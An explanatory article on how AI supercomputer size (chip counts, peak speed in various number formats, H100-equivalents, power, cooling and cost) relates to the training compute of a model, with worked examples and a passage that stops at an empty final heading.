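# AI supercomputer size and what it reveals about training runs

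## How a training run uses a supercomputer

An AI supercomputer is a large set of specialized chips, joined by a fast network, that can work together on a single job. AI companies use these systems to train large models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, and to run those models for customers. They describe a system by its number of chips, peak speed, electrical power in gigawatts or price in dollars. Many people treat these figures as a sign of who can train the strongest model, because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, mostly because the supercomputers became larger and faster.

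The computation that goes into one model can be far smaller than the size of the supercomputer suggests, because large systems open in stages, their owners often divide them among several teams or customers, and no system runs at its peak speed for months on end.

### One training step

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training starts with parameters that predict badly and improves them by repeating the same step a great many times.

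*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the chips run text through the model to predict the next token at every position, then compare each prediction with the actual token. In the backward pass, they work back through the model from the error and compute a gradient for each parameter, a number that shows how the error would change if that parameter changed. In the third phase, they repeat both passes for one small batch of text after another and add up the gradients. Finally, they update the model by moving every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. A step usually covers one to ten million tokens, and the next step has to start from the updated parameters.

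Nearly all of the computation in a training run is multiplication and addition. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the rule of thumb that the forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token and the backward pass takes another four. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 600 billion operations per token. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for any given token, and only the active parameters count in this calculation.

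### Why the work needs thousands of chips

Training a large model on one chip would take far too long. Avesani and colleagues timed the training of a very small model, a version of GPT-2 with about 128 million parameters, on one Nvidia L40S chip. It processed about 105,000 tokens per second, at which rate 3 billion tokens would take about eight hours. They then estimated that a model ten times as large, trained on a trillion tokens, would take more than three years. That estimate is crude, since it assumes that speed falls exactly in proportion to the model's size, but current models are much larger and are trained on much more text.

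Large models also need more memory than a single chip has. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters fills 200 gigabytes before training begins. Training often needs four to ten times that, because the chips must also store gradients, intermediate results and the running averages that guide each update. According to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, a Google TPU v5p chip with 96 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of at most about 9 billion parameters for training, with no room left for intermediate results.

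So developers split the work. The simplest way is to give each chip a full copy of the model and different text to process. In one of Avesani and colleagues' examples, eight chips split a step of 524,288 tokens, so each processes 65,536. Because the chips process different text, they compute different gradients, and the eight copies would diverge if each chip used only its own. The chips therefore exchange and combine their gradients so that they all make the same update. Even for the tiny GPT-2 model, the gradients come to about 256 megabytes per step. The same calculation gives 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters.

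When the model is too large for one chip, developers also split the model itself. They can place successive layers on different chips, with each chip passing its intermediate results to the next, or divide the calculations within a layer among several chips. The second method requires those chips to exchange results several times in every layer. Large runs generally combine these methods.

A training run needs a supercomputer, not just a large stock of chips, because the chips must exchange so much data. OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* (2022) describes the task as getting many chips to perform "a single synchronized calculation". Usually, no chip can begin the next step until the gradients from all the others have arrived, so one slow chip can hold up thousands. Some methods skip this wait, but the model then learns less from the same amount of computation, and OpenAI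 noted that people generally use the synchronous approach. Adding chips gives each one a smaller share of the text to process, but the gradients it must exchange stay the same size, so beyond some point the speed of the network limits the speed of training.

### Speed and total work

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind that makes up most of a training step. A supercomputer's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Training compute therefore depends on both the supercomputer's speed and how long the training run lasts.

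A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second, performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). This speed is close to the peak of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip when it works with 16-bit numbers. A thousand such chips have a combined speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and perform 8.64 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Ten thousand chips are ten times as fast, so they would complete the same amount of training compute in ten days.

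People often confuse the two, partly because the abbreviation "FLOPs" can stand for either. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* proposes dropping it for that reason. One commenter, who had worked on measurements of training compute, said readers had often mistaken those totals for a measure of performance. The commenter doubted that the abbreviation was the whole problem and suspected that many readers did not understand what the numbers measured.

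### From chip to campus

An AI chip is a processor built for this arithmetic. To identify one, Pilz and colleagues look for circuits dedicated to multiplying large tables of numbers, support for the compact number formats common in AI, and very fast memory. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, while Google designs its own, called TPUs. A server is one computer that typically contains four to eight of these chips, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). A rack is the cabinet that holds the servers. One current Nvidia design puts 72 chips in a rack and connects them with much faster links than those between racks.

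A cluster, in the strict sense, is an AI supercomputer: many racks on one network that can run one job. A data center is the building, or group of neighboring buildings, that houses the chips. A campus is the site on which the buildings stand. Cluster, data center and campus are easy to confuse because a cluster can fill several buildings, and a campus can hold chips that share no fast network.

Papers from Meta show that usage is loose even within one company, where "data center" can mean one building or five. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a 150-megawatt facility with 83,000 GPUs in five buildings. It calls the facility a data center in some places and a cluster in others, and adds that it is part of a larger 1-gigawatt cluster. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) uses "data center"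 for a single building, and a training cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs often needs several of them.

The research group Epoch AI, which tracks these facilities through satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one AI data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 kilometers) and share a hardware owner or operator. It does not distinguish a campus from a single building, and the buildings "may or may not be networked together". That definition is sensible for measuring how much computing power exists, but it leaves out whether the buildings are networked, which matters most for how much of that power one training run could use. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) also uses "cluster" more loosely than the strict sense, for a large group of chips on one campus that is only sometimes set up as an AI supercomputer.

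Even when chips are connected by a network, distance slows the messages between them. Si and colleagues report that in Meta's system, a message between chips in neighboring racks takes seven times as long as one within a rack. A message between separate zones of a building takes fifteen times as long, and one between buildings takes thirty times as long.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

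The step described above, in which the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text, is called pretraining. It produces a model with broad knowledge but little practice at carrying out tasks. Developers then train the model in other ways, and reinforcement learning has become a large part of this later training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program. A test or another model scores the attempts, and the training system changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

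Inference means running a model without changing it, for instance to answer a customer's question. It involves no backward pass or update, and separate requests don't have to wait for each other. Erben and colleagues point out that companies can therefore spread inference over smaller sites in many places. A system whose chips are busy may be running only inference.

Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference, since the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures for Reflection AI's model Beam. Pretraining took 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days. The main round of reinforcement learning took about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts. For every GPU that updated the model, another 3.9 to 5.4 ran it, so roughly four-fifths of the GPUs, and at times more, were doing inference.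 The attempts also needed a separate set of isolated test environments, which Reflection spread over more than 20 clusters in four regions.

The "number of chips used in training" therefore means different things in the two phases. In pretraining, all 6,144 GPUs ran the forward and backward passes in sync, while in the other phase most of the 10,500 GPUs never computed a gradient.

### From announcement to training compute

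Five quantities connect a company's announcement with the training compute of a model. Announced capacity is what the company says the system has or will have. Operational capacity is the part that can actually run jobs on a given date, with chips, power and cooling all in place. Then come the share of those chips that one run gets, the length of the run, and utilization, the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the training arithmetic achieves. Multiplied together with the peak speed of one chip, they give:

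training compute = announced chips × fraction operational × share given to the run × peak speed per chip × length in seconds × utilization

The second half of this is the standard formula, which Erben and colleagues write in terms of chips used, peak speed, duration and utilization. An outsider has to work through the first half before the formula applies.

In an invented example, a company announces 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An observer assumes that all of them will train one model for 100 days at full speed. But only 80% of the chips are running when training starts, and the run uses three-quarters of those for 80 days at 40% utilization.

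| Link in the chain | Invented value | Training compute so far |
|---|---|---|
| Announced capacity | 100,000 chips for 100 days | 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Operational capacity | 80% of the chips | 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Share given to the run | 75% of those | 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Length of the run | 80 days instead of 100 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Utilization | 40% of peak speed | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

None of these values is unusual, yet the model receives less than a fifth of the computation the announcement seemed to imply. Errors in the values also multiply, so if each of the four reductions left a quarter less than the table assumes, the result would drop by another two-thirds.

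Outsiders can also learn more about some links than others. Announcements are public, and satellite images show a good deal about construction, but the share is much harder to determine. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that even a perfect analysis of a site sometimes leaves open who uses it and how much of it they use, because rental agreements are often secret. Satellite images also can't show reductions within a rack. Reflection assigned only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack to its main job and kept the rest as spares, which ran less important work in the meantime.

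Unlike the other factors, the length of a run is not really a loss. Runs for leading models usually last two to four months, and a company with fewer chips can make up for some of the difference by training for longer. Some models need more than one calculation. Beam's pretraining and reinforcement learning ran on different numbers of chips for different lengths of time, so its training compute is the sum of a separate calculation for each stage.

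## Measuring size by chip count and peak speed

Calculating training compute starts with the number of chips and the peak speed of each. A company can truthfully quote several different numbers for the same hardware, and the largest can be more than ten times the smallest.

### Chip count

Counting chips works well for comparing systems that use the same chip, but badly for comparing systems across chip generations. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, had 27,648 chips. The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000. That is about seven times as many, but Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus was more than 50 times as fast. Among the leading systems they studied, the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year, so a chip count misses roughly half of the growth.

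It also isn't always clear what counts as a chip. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" module that joins two B200 GPUs to an ordinary processor, and the GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 36 such modules, or 72 GPUs. Read literally, "50,000 GB200s" means 100,000 GPUs, and "50,000 GB200 NVL72s" means 3.6 million. Epoch AI says that industry sources that write something like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs, but it checks each case against other sources.

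Nvidia has added to the confusion by changing how it counts GPUs. Each of these GPUs is a package containing two pieces of silicon, called dies. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that Nvidia would count dies instead of packages from its next generation, Rubin, onwards. A rack with 72 Rubin packages would be called NVL144, although it was built much like the NVL72. Nvidia has since gone back to counting packages, and its current specifications list the rack as Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 GPUs. Readers of 2025 articles about "NVL144" racks therefore have to halve the GPU count to match the current specifications.

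### Peak speed

Peak speed takes the differences between chips into account:

peak speed of a system = number of chips × peak speed per chip

A chip's peak speed is a theoretical maximum from the manufacturer's data sheet. It is the speed the chip would reach if its arithmetic circuits were busy all the time, and it depends heavily on the number format.

A computer can store the same number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding, but the numbers take up less memory and the circuits that multiply them can be smaller, so a chip can process more of them per second. Neural networks tolerate rounding well. Developers trained them mostly with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s and moved to 16 bits late in that decade. Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use 8 bits. Outsiders can rarely check this for a particular model because developers usually don't report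 the format, as Pilz and colleagues note.

A feature called sparsity can also double the speed listed on a chip's data sheet. If a developer sets two of every four neighboring parameters to zero, the chip can skip the multiplications that involve those zeros. Nvidia describes the feature as doubling the performance of the chip's matrix circuits, but the doubled figure counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. Patel and colleagues write that "no one uses" this kind of sparsity, and Epoch AI also assumes that large training runs don't use it. Engineers call the figure without sparsity "dense".

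Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs show how much these choices matter. An exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Number format | Peak per GPU (petaFLOP/s) | Peak of the site (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, with sparsity | 50 | 2,000 |
| 4-bit, dense | 35 | 1,400 |
| 8-bit, dense | 17.5 | 700 |
| 16-bit, dense | 4 | 160 |

The site's peak speed is "2 zettaFLOP/s" in the first row and less than a tenth of that in the last, although the chips are the same. The relevant figure for a training run in 8-bit numbers is 700 exaFLOP/s.

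Halving a headline figure to remove sparsity does not always work. It is correct for the H100, as Nvidia notes in the chip's data sheet, but Rubin's 4-bit figure falls only from 50 petaFLOP/s to 35. Comparisons between products can also mislead. Nvidia lists 360 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits for a GB200 rack and 288 for the newer Rubin rack, which makes the new rack look slower, but only the GB200 figure includes sparsity. Without it, a GB200 rack reaches 180, based on the dense 16-bit speed of 2.5 petaFLOP/s per GPU given by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that Rubin would reach 50 petaFLOP/s of dense 4-bit computation, but Nvidia now lists that figure as the speed with sparsity.

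### H100-equivalents

Since systems contain different chips, analysts often convert their speed into a number of Nvidia H100s. The conversion needs the speed of one H100. Nvidia lists 3,958 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits for the main version of the chip, or 3.958 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This includes sparsity, so Epoch AI divides it by two:

3.958 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 2 = 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

H100-equivalents (H100e) = peak 8-bit speed of the system ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

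The data sheet also lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s as the 16-bit speed with sparsity, so it is easy to take the wrong figure. The dense 16-bit speed is half that, about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. H100s also vary in speed, and the version that plugs into a standard server slot has an 8-bit peak about a quarter lower.

By this formula, each GPU in a GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and each Rubin GPU as about 8.8, so the site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs comes to about 354,000 H100e. If its owner trained in 16-bit numbers, the site should be compared with H100s at their 16-bit speed, and it would equal only about 162,000 of them. Dividing the advertised 2 zettaFLOP/s by the standard figure would incorrectly give a million.

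For older systems, the choice of format can instead understate their size. In its database of GPU clusters, Epoch AI divides a system's highest peak speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits by the 8-bit speed of an H100. Frontier, a US government supercomputer with 37,632 AMD chips, comes out at 7,283 H100e. But its chips are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so the calculation compares their 16-bit speed with an H100's 8-bit speed. With both at 16 bits, Frontier is equivalent to about 14,600 H100s. Epoch AI warns that the unit "isn't a well defined measurement" and that readers should treat it as giving a sense of size, but says it works fairly well for comparing supercomputers built since about 2021.

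H100 equivalents (H100e) seem adequate for rough comparisons. A system with 500,000 H100e is much larger than one with 50,000, whichever number format the analyst used, but a 50% difference between two systems with different chips may mean very little.

### Total Processing Performance

US export controls use another measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), to help decide which chips need a license for sale abroad. It multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

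TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length

The formula for this in the rules is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, and the 2 is there because each operation is one multiplication and one addition. The calculation uses the speed for dense computation and the number format that gives the highest result.

Multiplying speed by bit length largely removes the advantage in rated speed that a chip gets from a shorter format. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and half as many at 16, so its TPP is about 15,800 at both lengths. A GPU in a GB200 has a TPP of 40,000 at 16, 8 and 4 bits. This works only if speed doubles whenever the bit length halves. Rubin's speed more than doubles between 16 and 8 bits, so its TPP is 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8. Nvidia has devoted more of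 the chip to short formats, and the higher figure describes the chip accurately only for work that can use them.

TPP describes a single chip. An analyst could add up the TPP of every chip in a supercomputer, but the total would leave out the same things as peak speed.

### What peak speed omits

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so it must perform about 590 operations per byte read to reach its peak 8-bit speed. Training can often reach this ratio because the chip uses the same parameters for many tokens at once. When a model generates an answer one token at a time, the chip may do only a few operations with each parameter before it needs the next, and then memory bandwidth limits the speed. Pilz and colleagues give the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China. It has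 about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but performs about as well on some inference work because of its high memory bandwidth.

Supercomputers with equal peak speeds can therefore differ considerably in memory and memory bandwidth. A Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100s by peak speed, but it has only 3.6 times the memory of one H100 and 5.7 times the memory bandwidth. Together, 8.8 H100s would hold more than twice as much data as one Rubin.

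The headline figure also covers only the circuits that multiply large tables of numbers. Separate, slower circuits handle the other calculations models need, such as the exponentials in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. According to Patel and colleagues, on the H100's generation of chips the exponentials in attention take half as long as the multiplications at 16 bits and just as long at 8 bits, because the switch to 8 bits halves only the multiplication time. Programmers can overlap the two, but never perfectly, so doubling the peak speed less than doubles the actual speed.

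Peak speed also doesn't account for the network or the software. Unconnected chips in a warehouse have the same peak speed as the same chips networked into a supercomputer. Pilz and colleagues included systems with weak networks in their data because the owner can usually upgrade the network for about 10–20% of the system's total cost. The cost of fixing poor software is harder to estimate. They cite an assessment by SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X chip was less useful for large-scale training than the H100, despite a higher theoretical speed.

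### The TOP500 ranking

The TOP500, the best-known list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ranks machines by measured speed instead of the speed on their data sheets. Owners run High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit numbers, and submit the speed it reaches. Scientists need that precision for work such as physical simulations, where rounding errors can build up.

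LineShine, a Chinese system, leads TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list. It reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s on the HPL benchmark, 80% of its theoretical peak. The American system El Capitan has a slightly higher peak but came second because it reached only 64% of that peak. Measured speed and ranking also depend on the test. On HPCG, a benchmark that strains memory much more, LineShine also came first, but with only 0.022 exaFLOP/s. On HPL-MxP, which does much of the work in shorter number formats, LineShine reached 7.92 exaFLOP/s and finished behind three systems it had beaten on HPL.

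AI companies often describe their hardware in terms taken from the TOP500 supercomputer ranking. Nvidia calls the GB200 NVL72 "an exascale computer in a single rack". Exascale means at least one exaFLOP/s, and in supercomputing the term normally refers to 64-bit speed. Only five systems on the TOP500 have reached it. Nvidia's rack passes one exaFLOP/s only with 4-bit numbers and sparsity, where its peak is 1.44 exaFLOP/s. Its 64-bit peak is 0.00288 exaFLOP/s, so reaching one exaFLOP/s at 64 bits would take about 350 racks running at peak speed.

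By mixing measures in the same way, the owner of the 40,000 Rubin GPUs could claim a system about 900 times as fast as LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer. The arithmetic would be correct, but it would compare the site's theoretical 4-bit peak with sparsity, 2,000 exaFLOP/s, to LineShine's measured 64-bit speed. Each Rubin GPU has a 64-bit peak of 33 teraFLOP/s, which gives the whole site 1.3 exaFLOP/s, less than half of LineShine's peak of 2.7. However, Lockwood's online notes on Rubin also list 200 teraFLOP/s per GPU when the chip emulates 64-bit arithmetic with its other circuits. On that figure, the site would have about three times LineShine's peak.

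The Rubin site would be much faster than LineShine for AI work, but a claim of "900 times" exaggerates the advantage. The site's 16-bit peak is about 20 times LineShine's HPL-MxP result, and even this ratio compares a theoretical speed with a measured one.

The gap between older systems also depends on how speed is measured. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses H100s, and Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs, are close on the TOP500, at 0.56 and 0.44 exaFLOP/s. But Pilz and colleagues put Eagle's peak 8-bit speed at nearly seven times Fugaku's.

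The top of the list may not include the fastest system for 64-bit work. Participation is voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to tie up a valuable system and its engineers for the test, or to tell competitors how large it is. Colossus is absent from the top ten, though its 200,000 chips, a mix of H100s and the equally fast H200s, would have a combined 64-bit peak of about 13 exaFLOP/s, nearly five times LineShine's. In November, TOP500 (2026) announced that the top ten had not changed since June and that only 27 systems on the list were new, the fewest ever.

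Newer AI systems might do worse on this test than Colossus would. Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit circuits from the GB300, the successor to the GB200, to make room for 4- and 6-bit ones. A GB300 rack has a 64-bit peak of 100 teraFLOP/s, down from 2,880 for a GB200 rack. Two hundred thousand GB300 GPUs would have about half the 64-bit peak of the system in tenth place, but their 8-bit peak would be far above that of Colossus.

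### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons, comes closer to the work AI companies do. It measures how long a system takes to train a specified model to a target quality. The result depends on the chips, memory, network and software together, so it can reveal weaknesses that don't appear on a data sheet.

Training benchmarks don't show which company has the largest system, because they measure time, and a short time can come from better software as well as from more chips. The test models need far less computation than a leading commercial model, so thousands of chips can train one quickly, and adding more eventually reduces the time very little. Companies also choose how many chips to enter. An entry with 10,000 chips shows that the company could run at least that many on one job, but it may own ten times as many.

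Submission to MLPerf and the TOP500 is voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues judged that both had too few entries to track trends in AI supercomputers reliably. They used published MLPerf results to help find systems for their own database, then calculated the speed of most systems from the number of chips and the chips' data sheets.

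## Estimating size from power, cooling and permits

Many owners do not disclose how many chips a site holds, so outsiders cannot simply multiply the number of chips by their data-sheet speed. They can start from electricity use instead. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs at more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in other data centers. Cooling thousands of these racks takes large equipment that usually stands outdoors, where it is hard to hide.

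### What "one gigawatt" means

A figure in gigawatts can refer to several quantities. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and the losses in power supplies. The grid connection is what the utility can deliver through the site's substations. It may differ from both IT power and total facility power, because some sites run partly on their own gas turbines and some have substations sized for buildings that do not exist yet. Average draw is the power the site uses, averaged over a month or a year.

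Engineers relate IT power to facility power through power usage effectiveness (PUE). Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*, define it as the total electricity a facility uses divided by the electricity its IT equipment uses. A PUE of 1.3 means that cooling and other overheads add 30%. This is an average over time, whereas Epoch AI needs a ratio between capacities, which it calls peak PUE:

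total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for other owners, unless evidence about a site suggests another value. Peak PUE is usually a little higher than the average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025.

Power figures for a single site can differ widely depending on what they measure. Stargate Abilene is a campus of eight buildings in Texas where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists the site's IT power and its two substations. The other rows below follow from Epoch AI's usual ratios and its estimate of 147 megawatts (MW) of facility power per building.

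| Quantity | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|
| AI servers alone | about 720 MW |
| IT power | 824 MW |
| Total facility power | about 1,180 MW |
| Substation capacity | about 1,200 MW |
| Average draw, if typical for AI data centers | about 710–940 MW |

Abilene can correctly be called a 1.2-gigawatt or a 0.8-gigawatt site, depending on which power is counted. Some companies quote the figure in the first row. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, told investors that the first cluster at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis had "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". In *Colossus 2* (2026), Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers alone, which makes the IT power 239 MW. The chips use less power than the servers, and Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that chips use less than half of an AI data center's power.

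Average draw is the hardest of these to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, it is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. But even busy chips can draw less than their rating. Newkirk and colleagues analyzed measurements from eight-H100 servers rated at 10.2 kilowatts each and found that even demanding training used no more than 76% of that on average. Dividing a site's electricity use by the rated power per chip would therefore give too low a chip count. Capacity is also sometimes reported as draw, as when Epoch AI's overview describes Colossus 2 as "drawing 1,246 MW".

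### Finding a site and reading its permits

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media. It finds others by accident, as when researchers looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. When the researchers know only the county, they search satellite images for buildings that resemble the owner's other sites. They found Amazon's data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, by looking for buildings like those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

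From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, but analysts can recognize it by its combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-meter pixels, which are sharp enough to date when land was cleared and when a roof was finished. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

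Permits provide some details that the images don't. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a US data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and local governments often put the documents online. The documents list the number and capacity of the generators, and sometimes include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Companies often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, in which case the generators' combined capacity gives a first estimate of facility power. This method works less well for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have much less backup than they would need to run at peak.

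Permits also describe plans, which may differ from what a company builds. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines but photographs from an airplane showed 35 in April 2025. The study also used images to estimate the site's grid connection. One substation was about the same size as another that the local utility had labeled as 150 MW, which suggested that its capacity was also 150 MW. The utility later announced the same figure.

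### Counting fans

In modern AI data centers, a liquid carries heat from the chips to water, which takes it out of the room. A refrigeration unit connected to a cooling tower can then cool the water, with evaporation removing the heat. An air-cooled chiller can do this instead by blowing outside air over its refrigerant coils, which evaporates no water. The two are distinguishable from above because cooling towers have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones (24 per chiller at Abilene).

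Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. The analysts then count the units and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lights rather than computing equipment. It is greater than 1 but smaller than the peak PUE.

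Epoch AI checked the first part of this calculation at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Images of one building show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is about 4.4 kilowatts of cooling for every three gallons per minute, which gives 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's figure.

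This result supports the step from fans to cooling capacity, but it does not test the step from cooling capacity to IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building, well under half of what those towers could cool. Either the building has much more cooling than it needs or Epoch AI gave more weight to other evidence. In both cases, applying the formula to the towers alone would have greatly overestimated IT power.

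### From power to chips

If a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, analysts can calculate IT power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14, which allows for computing equipment outside the AI servers. It trusts this route more than the cooling model, but companies seldom publish the numbers it requires. More often, the analysts have an estimate of IT power and want the number of chips:

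number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is a single chip's data sheet rating. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and network parts in the same server. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the two overheads combined, a value it took from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. Such a chip rated at 1 kilowatt therefore accounts for 1.74 kilowatts of IT power.

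The last formula requires the chip type, which satellite images don't show. Epoch AI infers it from the owner and the date, using its separate estimates of which companies own which chips. For Nvidia's largest customers, it bases those estimates on Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. It assumes that chips start operating about three months after they are sold. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, this method gives a mix of two generations of Google's TPUs. Epoch AI can then use the chip type and quantity to calculate peak 8-bit speed and convert it to H100-equivalents (H100e).

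Estimates of computing capacity based on power depend heavily on which chips a building is assumed to contain. The three completed buildings at Omaha each have an estimated 79 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI estimates about 40,000 H100e for the first and 111,000 for the third, which opened two years later, entirely because it assumes they contain different chips.

One gigawatt of IT power therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed computing speed. Newkirk and colleagues give a rating of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip H100 server, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. For the newer GB200, SpaceX's figure of 210 MW for 110,000 GPUs works out to about 1.9 kilowatts per GPU.

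| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Server power per GPU | 1.28 kW | 1.91 kW |
| IT power per GPU (× 1.14) | 1.45 kW | 2.18 kW |
| GPUs per gigawatt of IT power | about 690,000 | about 460,000 |
| H100e per gigawatt of IT power | about 690,000 | about 1.16 million |

The newer site has a third fewer GPUs but about 70% more peak speed. Two other sources give similar results for the GB200. The racks at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin are rated at 140 kilowatts each, according to Lockwood, which works out at 450,000 GPUs per gigawatt. Abilene's first building has about 50,000 GPUs and 103 megawatts of IT power, which implies 485,000 GPUs per gigawatt.

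If the announced gigawatt is total facility power, the same site has only 714 MW for IT equipment at a peak PUE of 1.4, enough for about 330,000 GB200 GPUs (830,000 H100 equivalents).

The conversion also varies between manufacturers, so ranking sites by power does not reliably rank them by computing speed. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has 1,037 MW of IT power and Abilene has 824 MW, but Epoch AI estimates 818,000 H100e for New Carlisle and 1,019,000 for Abilene. The gap is wider with Huawei's own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 81,000 H100e for a 170 MW site in China, or less than half a million H100e per gigawatt.

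### Cost as a measure of size

Companies also announce the size of their sites in dollars. Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. Its earlier announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), gave a higher figure, $44 billion, because it measured cost per gigawatt of server power. Dividing that figure by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Per gigawatt of total facility power, both estimates come to about $30 billion.

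By this rule, $10 billion buys about 260 MW of IT power, or around 300,000 H100e if the chips are GB200s. This is only a rough guide because Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every kind of chip, whereas actual costs depend on negotiated chip prices, local wages and tax breaks. The rule gives $6.4 billion for Horinger's 81,000 H100e and $7.8 billion for the 255,000 H100e in Abilene's first two buildings. Epoch AI also calculates the dollar figures in its site records from IT power, so they are not separate evidence of a site's size.

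### How accurate the estimates are

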